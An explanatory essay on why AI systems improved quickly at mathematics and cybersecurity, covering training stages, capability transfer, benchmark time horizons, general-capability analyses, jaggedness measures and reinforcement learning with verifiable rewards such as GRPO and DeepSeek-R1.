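# Why AI became strong at mathematics and cybersecurity, and why no theory yet predicts which skills carry over

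## How language models acquire abilities, and what it would mean to predict them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported a day later that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Less than two weeks after that, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models, reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. AISI had expected no model released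 in 2026 to pass this test, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted. No agreed method would have let anyone predict these results, or predict that other kinds of work would improve more slowly.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers set the network a task, measure its error, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. They do not write rules for language or arithmetic into it. The sum 4,786 + 3,657 = 8,443 can show what each stage of this process contributes.

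Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word or number. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its error there is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 2.30 nats when *p* is 0.1 and 0.11 nats when *p* is 0.9. The model's loss is the average error over a large sample of text, and pretraining reduces this loss.

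Suppose the training text includes a worksheet that reads "4,786 + 3,657 =", followed by the answer. The model can lower its loss here by storing this particular sum, or by learning something like column addition, which also works on sums it has never seen. We can't tell which it has done from a correct answer alone. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI trained models on examples of addition and found that the models reproduced the examples but failed on new sums. The researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and those models did learn to add numbers they had not seen. They called this late and abrupt change grokking. These models saw the same sums over and over, unlike a large model trained on ordinary text, so the experiment is weak evidence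 about how a large model learns to add. But it does show that a model can answer every training example correctly without having learned addition.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the question "What is 4,786 + 3,657?", it may answer, or it may continue with a second exercise, as worksheets do. All later training is called post-training, and it changes this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, in this case questions followed by worked solutions. People write some of these examples, but often a stronger model generates them, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. This suggests that fine-tuning relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

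In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating examples. Each attempt is scored, and an update rule adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less. The scores can come from human preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, which for the sum above is one line of code that tests whether the final number equals 8,443. If the model makes sixteen attempts and five end in 8,443, training raises the probability of what the model wrote in those five, including whatever habits of working led to the answer. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that automatic grading appeals to developers because its main limit is computing power, whereas human grading limits the model to as many attempts as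 the developer can pay people to mark.

### Written reasoning, tools and tests

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. To give the answer 8,443 at once, it must work out all the carries before writing anything. If it first writes that 6 and 7 make 13, and then that 8, 5 and the carried 1 make 14, it can use those lines when it produces later tokens. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a sharp jump in models' ability to add large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than the slow improvement one might have expected as models grew.

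Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 models, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Developers can also use more computation on a finished model, by letting it write for longer or by having it attempt the same problem many times and keeping one answer. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of puzzles. The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them.

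An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. This software, called scaffolding, passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser or a command line, then returns the result as text for the model to read, repeating until the task ends. An agent that can run code can use a calculator to find a sum even if the model cannot add on its own. So whether "AI can add" may depend on whether "AI" means the model's weights or the whole system. The same ambiguity arises in cybersecurity, where a model works by issuing commands and reading the results.

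A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a thousand new sums marked right or wrong. A model's score also depends on how many attempts, which tools and how much text the testers allow. A benchmark becomes less useful once a model nearly always passes it, because it can no longer show how much more the model could do. AISI, for example, measures a model's time horizon on security tasks, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May 2026 two models were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited test suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report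 2026*, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do a lot to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

### What counts as transfer

Capability transfer is a change in performance on tasks of one kind caused by training on tasks of another kind. To measure it, one takes two copies of the same model, trains one copy on tasks of kind A, leaves the other alone (or, better, trains it for as long on something unrelated), and tests both on tasks of kind B. Writing S_B for the score on B:

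transfer from A to B = S_B (copy trained on A) − S_B (copy not trained on A)

Training a model on one skill may damage another. A model drilled in addition might improve at subtraction, at word problems, at sums posed in French, or only at addition. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that he was impressed by a roughly similar case, in which a model learns to solve mathematics problems in English, reads some French literature, and can then solve mathematics problems in French.

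A model that has memorised test answers can appear to have transferred a skill. If the line "4,786 + 3,657 = 8,443" was in the training text, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says most developers neither track nor disclose such overlap between training data and tests. Testing models on new problems is the obvious remedy, and altering existing problems also helps. Adding irrelevant information to a mathematics question can significantly reduce models' accuracy, though it should make no difference to a solver with a sound method.

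Transfer is hard to distinguish from drawing out an ability the model already had. When step-by-step prompting improves a model's addition, the model could already add if it wrote out its steps, because prompting doesn't change its weights. Training can have the same effect as a prompt. For example, a model trained on mathematics might get better at logic puzzles only because it now writes out its steps. A good prompt might have produced the same gain in a copy without that training, so a fair comparison has to give that copy its best prompt, some worked examples and several tries. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to recent studies in which post-training often drew out latent abilities, so models with similar pretraining compute differed widely in what they could do.

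The boundary between learning a new skill and making an old one reliable is not sharp. A base model that gets a sum right once in a thousand attempts can add in some sense, so if training makes it right every time, the change can be described either way.

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for commercial products. OpenAI's Deep Research, a system for research on the web, won strong reviews, and OpenAI said it had trained the system with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. OpenAI may have found a way to grade web research automatically and at scale, in which case the product shows what direct training can do. It is also possible that earlier training on mathematics and code had made the underlying model so quick to learn that a little browsing data was enough, which would be transfer. Toner, who raised the case, could not tell which explanation was right.

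### Three questions and a standard

Once a developer has chosen the size of its next model, the pretraining text and the post-training tasks, a predictive theory would have to let the developer answer three questions before training begins.

Of the three questions, the easiest to answer is how well the model will predict text, which is measured by its loss. It is easiest because researchers have scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute.

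Downstream tasks are the ones people care about for their own sake, and a model's loss does not determine which of them it can do. If the answers to sums make up one token in a million of the text, a model that goes from guessing blindly among ten digits to being certain of the right one saves 2.30 nats on each of those tokens, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000023. Nobody would notice that change, even though the model has learned to add. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites earlier work showing that task scores often follow simple curves in training compute under controlled conditions. Among real developers, however, conditions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and noted that experts disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in capability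 are.

Predicting a model's abilities also means predicting how training on one task will affect performance on another. For example, a developer that can grade mathematics and code automatically would want to know whether training on them will also improve its model's legal analysis, or whether law needs separate training. Toner thought researchers had no principled understanding of why models do well beyond what they were trained on, and could not predict how far performance on one task would carry over to another. The Riemann proof did not settle the question. In its report on the proof, Understanding AI still considered it possible that models would solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

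An answer to any of these questions counts as a prediction here if someone states it before the training run, gives it an error range, and applies it to tasks on which the model did not train. For example, someone might predict with 80% confidence that a model will score between 40% and 55% on an unseen set of legal problems after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Over many such forecasts, about four in five results should fall inside the stated range. The test excludes tasks used in training because training on the test tasks, or on tasks chosen to resemble them, can make scores look more predictable than they are.

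AISI's forecast that its simulated network, Zero Energy, would remain unsolved until a certain date was a partial prediction of ability. It was specific enough to fail, and it did fail when GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. Those runs were not quite the test AISI had made the forecast about, because a configuration error started the models further inside the network than intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. There were also no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not identify what in a model's training produces the skill to pass the test.

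Extrapolating a trend has a similar limit. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for security tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that two later models well exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. To tell, it would have needed some explanation of why the time horizon was growing at the rate it was.

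Explaining a gain afterwards is much easier than predicting it, because one can choose among explanations when the result is already known. In double descent, for example, the error of some networks falls, rises and then falls again as they grow. At a single conference, Lauro Langosco and his colleagues claimed that double descent and grokking are aspects of one phenomenon, while Alicia Curth and her colleagues argued that double descent is an illusion that arises from using the number of weights to measure a model's complexity. Both groups were explaining curves that researchers had already seen. But Barak told MIT Technology Review that even with the finished models available, it is not straightforward to say why certain capabilities emerged when they did. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the hopeful case that a "mechanics" of the learning process is taking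 shape from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, but such a theory does not seem to exist yet.

Something closer to the standard may be possible on a very small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, includes a study of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Earlier research had traced this ability to a precursor, a component in the model's early layers that attends from each token to the one before it. The researchers tracked both in training snapshots of public Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the precursor's score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was only 0.019. By the next snapshot, the induction score was 0.93.

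The researchers had decided in advance to count the ability as acquired when a run reached half its maximum score. A single outlier late in one series of models broke that definition, so they had to replace it with absolute thresholds. This was a minor problem, but a forecast of "strong mathematics" or "dangerous hacking ability" would be far more vulnerable to it. The method also requires a training run already under way and a mechanism that researchers already understand. Nobody yet knows which component to watch for proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a web browser.

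## How uneven the gains have been across domains

We need a common unit to compare how fast AI has improved at mathematics and at operating a desktop computer. Percentage scores are unsuitable because a rise from 40% to 60% on an easy test may represent less progress than a rise from 0% to 5% on a hard one. The best-known attempt at such a unit is the time horizon, which rates tasks of every kind by how long they take a skilled person.

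### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is a broad comparison on this scale. METR is a research organisation that tests AI agents, and it had devised the measure for software and research tasks. To extend it to other domains, it took nine existing benchmarks, with their public scores and some estimate of how long each task takes a person, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

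chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a β of 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, the formula needs an extra term to account for lucky guesses.

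METR could estimate both *h* and β from leaderboards that gave results by task or by difficulty level. If a leaderboard gave only an overall percentage, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for *h*, which can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. The human times were often rough too. For MATH, a set of school competition problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, he used times he recalled from preparing for job interviews.

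Horizons for contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on small desktop and website tasks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would be about two years behind, which matches METR's estimate.

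The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The Tesla figure deserves less weight than the others because METR derived it from drivers' reports of how far they travelled before they had to take over, converted to time at assumed speeds. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for a comparison. The slow rate may therefore reflect Tesla's system more than self-driving in general.

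No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker updated through May 2026, still refers readers to the 2025 work for other domains. It adds that METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Performance varies widely even within software. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

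The study closest to a successor, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary work. It collected more than 60,000 ratings of what 41 language models produced on over 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each output without edits. Acceptance ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part. That spread is much narrower than the one METR found, but the researchers had first used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save little time, which would have removed many of the weakest areas.

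Mertens and colleagues also found that longer tasks were only a little harder for the models. When a task took a person ten times as long, acceptance fell by about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. On METR's scale, this is a slope (β) of about 0.08, and METR had treated a time horizon as meaningless where most models' β was below 0.25. When the curve is this flat, a rise in success from 50% to 57% would multiply the horizon by ten. This is why task length can double every 2.7 months in the study while the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. Doubling times in two domains are therefore comparable only if success falls about equally steeply with task length in both.

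### How quickly weak domains caught up

Some of the low scores of 2025 soon rose, and in mathematics, the strongest domain, they rose quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of unpublished problems run as a benchmark by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. The record later reached 19%, and then GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%. Epoch AI had corrected the test that June and reduced it to 43 problems, so the 98% is for a slightly different set of problems than the earlier scores.

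GPT-5.2 Pro's results on FrontierMath don't suggest that it trained on the benchmark's problems. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. The model solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Chance visibly affects scores this low, though. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

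AI models have improved quickly on abstract puzzles, which had looked like a lasting weakness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where people still have the advantage, cites ARC-AGI-2, on which 62% of human attempts succeeded while leading models scored under 5% at its release in 2025. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal itself. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

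AI has also improved at computer use, at least on short tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take people a median of about 112 seconds, and people complete around 73% of them. When the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* discussed the benchmark, the best systems completed a little over 40%. The website gentic.news has since listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8% on a revised version, with about ten models above the human level.

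Even leading models score low on longer computer tasks, according to Epoch AI. Its *OSWorld 2.0* describes a harder test of 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, roughly fifty times longer than in the earlier version. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. This rule partly explains the low scores, since an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently, would finish only a quarter of its tasks. But an expense claim that is mostly complete is of little use to someone who needs it filed, so the strict rule seems closer to what matters in practice.

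AI was still weak in two other areas in mid-2026. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and AI systems appeared to struggle to learn from their earlier attempts at it.

The gains are therefore uneven, but the weak domains change from year to year. Any explanation of the gains in mathematics and security has to allow for a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 and for the much poorer results in household robotics.

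### One general factor and an uneven profile

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* ranked models on a range of tests and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If skills were separate, one might expect the correlation between categories to be much lower.

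The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this agreement. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, using models that took several of the tests to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% for GPT-5, and 73% for a model with a capability of 160.

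Epoch AI also calculates the index from mathematics or software tests alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better at mathematics than its other results would suggest. These figures show how models differ from one another, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than everything else, because the method rescales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models were stronger at software engineering and weaker at mathematics than their general index would suggest, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point in two recent ones.

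Principal-component analysis is a way to estimate how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the index. One component, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, accounted for about half of the variation. Only one other accounted for more than would be expected from random data, and only slightly more. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as office work in a simulated company, and negative weights on video, visual prediction and the hardest mathematics. The paper's title refers to this component as "Claudiness" because the five models that scored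 highest on it were all versions of Claude.

The size of the general component depends heavily on which models are included. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a general component of 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. But newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which would make benchmark scores correlate even without a single underlying ability. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among pupils aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer examined shorter periods, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, though he acknowledges that the later group's four models are too few to confirm a change.

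An invented set of scores shows that models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method of evaluation, calls it inconsistent to hold both views.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Jigsaws | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Middle model | 60 | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Newer model | 90 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
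| Typical adult | 10 | 5 | 95 | 95 |

Excluding the adult, scores in mathematics, coding and jigsaws correlate perfectly across the three models, and a single component accounts for all of the variation. Yet the gap between mathematics and jigsaws grows from 25 points to 75. The analysis misses this gap because it first subtracts each column's average and rescales what remains. This removes information about how high or low each column is, so the general factor describes how the models differ from one another but not how uneven any one model's scores are.

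The ADeLe Team raises a better objection, which the laundry column illustrates. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, doesn't vary across models, so it cannot appear as a factor. This kind of analysis could therefore find one general ability in a group of models even if every model failed at half of the things people do.

Once the adult is included again, a single scale no longer works, because the adult is below every model at mathematics and above every model at jigsaws. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found this problem in real data and replaced the single index with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. By its estimates, at the end of August 2026 models had passed even committees of experts on scientific knowledge, while on puzzles they had probably passed the average person but no expert.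 The data were sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The analysis settled on these axes only after the researchers built in assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the general factor: a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves everything, and a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is perhaps stronger evidence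 for this view. Neither is decisive; a company might, for example, buy such data even if skills carried over well.

### Attempts to measure unevenness

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning takes computers little computation, while basic perception takes a lot. The word "jagged" came into use for this kind of unevenness through a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The study found that how hard a task seemed to people did not indicate whether AI could do it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and proposes a way to quantify jaggedness.

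The method compares the model with people on each task by subtracting the human average from the model's score, then dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. It caps the result at, say, 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill cannot outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, scores zero.

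Morris and colleagues compare models with people on two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the puzzle test, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. With two tasks, the index of unevenness is half the distance between the results, here 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tasks, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, so its index is 0.91 and it looks more even than the older model.

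Much of that smoothing may come from the tests. The maximum AIME score is 15, so no model can be more than 2.50 standard deviations above the average there, even if it can do original research. Gemini 3 Pro was almost at this limit, so only its puzzle score had much room to rise. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, because people's scores are spread differently on the two. Morris and colleagues also use different baselines, comparing the model with experts on mathematics and with people in general on puzzles. The mathematics result would presumably be much higher if the baseline were ordinary adults, and the model would then be more jagged. They offer the numbers only as an illustration and leave the full measurement of any model to future work.

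### What the comparisons may miss

All of these measures use people as the standard of difficulty. Working time is a reasonable guide in software, where a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong, but a poor one elsewhere. METR had to leave video out of its main comparison because models did nearly as well on hour-long videos as on short ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of METR's results, cautions that human time may not be the best label for difficulty in robotics. The second it takes a person to pick up a sock is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a machine.

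Whether AI agents or people do better also depends on how much time each side gets. Margondai and colleagues describe a test of AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Those results date from Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, and the agents have improved since.

A low score can also reflect the tools and settings a model is run with. OSWorld reports that more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. The 82.8% that gentic.news lists for Opus 4.7 came after a fix to the model's screen-zoom tool and a higher limit on how much it could write per turn. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's adapter changed the same model's score by 37 points.

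Benchmarks are easiest to build where answers are easy to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models' performance on them with reinforcement learning. People may also tend to write benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. Both tendencies would make overall AI progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI suspects there is also an opposite bias, because tests that the best models fail attract attention.

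The bias towards checkable work affects results even within software. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge a piece of work as a whole than when an automatic test checks it. If the same is true in other fields, scores will overstate AI's ability in domains with good automatic tests, and there will be few scores for the rest. METR found that the benchmarks it compared mostly omit the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Mertens and colleagues evaluated some of this work by asking experienced workers to grade it, but they covered only the parts that a language model could attempt in writing.

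## Training on answers that a program can check

The leading explanation for the rapid gains in mathematics and coding is that a program can check the answers. Developers could let a model attempt millions of problems in those fields while a program marked each attempt right or wrong, but they had no such program for legal advice or nursing. Judging this explanation requires knowing how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these marks to change the model's weights.

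### From a mark to a change in the weights

The best-documented method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) later called GRPO the "workhorse" of this kind of training.

The method begins by having the model write a group of answers to one problem, each with its own chain of thought. A verifier, which is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded, gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next step is to calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

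*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a contest problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the standard deviation over all the answers in the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it.

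An update then adjusts the weights so that the two right answers become more probable and the six wrong ones less. To keep any single update small, GRPO compares the probability of each token under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the answer. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the update tries to increase

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the stated range with the nearest limit. With an ε of 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a token in a right answer has become 20% more probable, or a token in a wrong answer 20% less probable. DeepSeek also added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many developers leave it out.

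GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a right answer includes a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes that mistake more probable too. The update also makes the sound opening steps of a wrong answer less probable. Sound steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so these misdirected updates should mostly cancel out over many problems. But this takes many attempts, which is one reason the time and compute needed for checking matter so much.

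### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however close some of the attempts were. The same happens if all eight are right.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 10%, this is 81%. At a success rate of 1% it is about 15%, and at 0.01% it is about 0.16%, so the model would need about 600 groups, or 10,000 attempts, for each group it could learn from. Problems that are too easy also waste attempts, because at a success rate of 99% only about 15% of groups contain a failure.

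A rare success gets more weight. With one right answer in eight, its advantage is 2.65 instead of 1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This helps a little with hard problems but not with those the model never solves, so the first successes have to come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

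### DeepSeek-R1 and later disclosures

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was the first detailed public account of large-scale RLVR. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The model received one reward for correct answers. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with an answer key, and for programming contests it ran the code against prepared tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked sections.

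Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks, fresh starts and the word "wait", though the reward depended only on correctness and layout. Part of the gain may have come from allowing longer answers, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

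R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in several stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives scores after each stage. The last two rows of the table show AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, tests of general helpfulness in which a language model compares answers.

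| | After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After more fine-tuning, including general tasks | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's model by 15 points, while its AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 and its Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. This is some of the better evidence for the leading explanation, because the model and developer are the same and the largest gain came where a program could check the answers. However, DeepSeek reported no results for a copy given the same amount of training on something else, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

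The approach spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later left the company, called RLVR the major new stage that developers added to training in 2025 (quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, 2025). Some companies still publish their methods. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward formula, clipping limits and starting model for a system that was built at the Chinese company Ant Group and still calculates advantages as DeepSeek did. But Toner pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish their methods, and in April 2026 Karpathy said only that the leading laboratories use "giant reinforcement learning environments". Without figures for how much of this training went to each subject, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress in mathematics it explains.

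### Wei's law and Karpathy's rule

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this explanation. He observed that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

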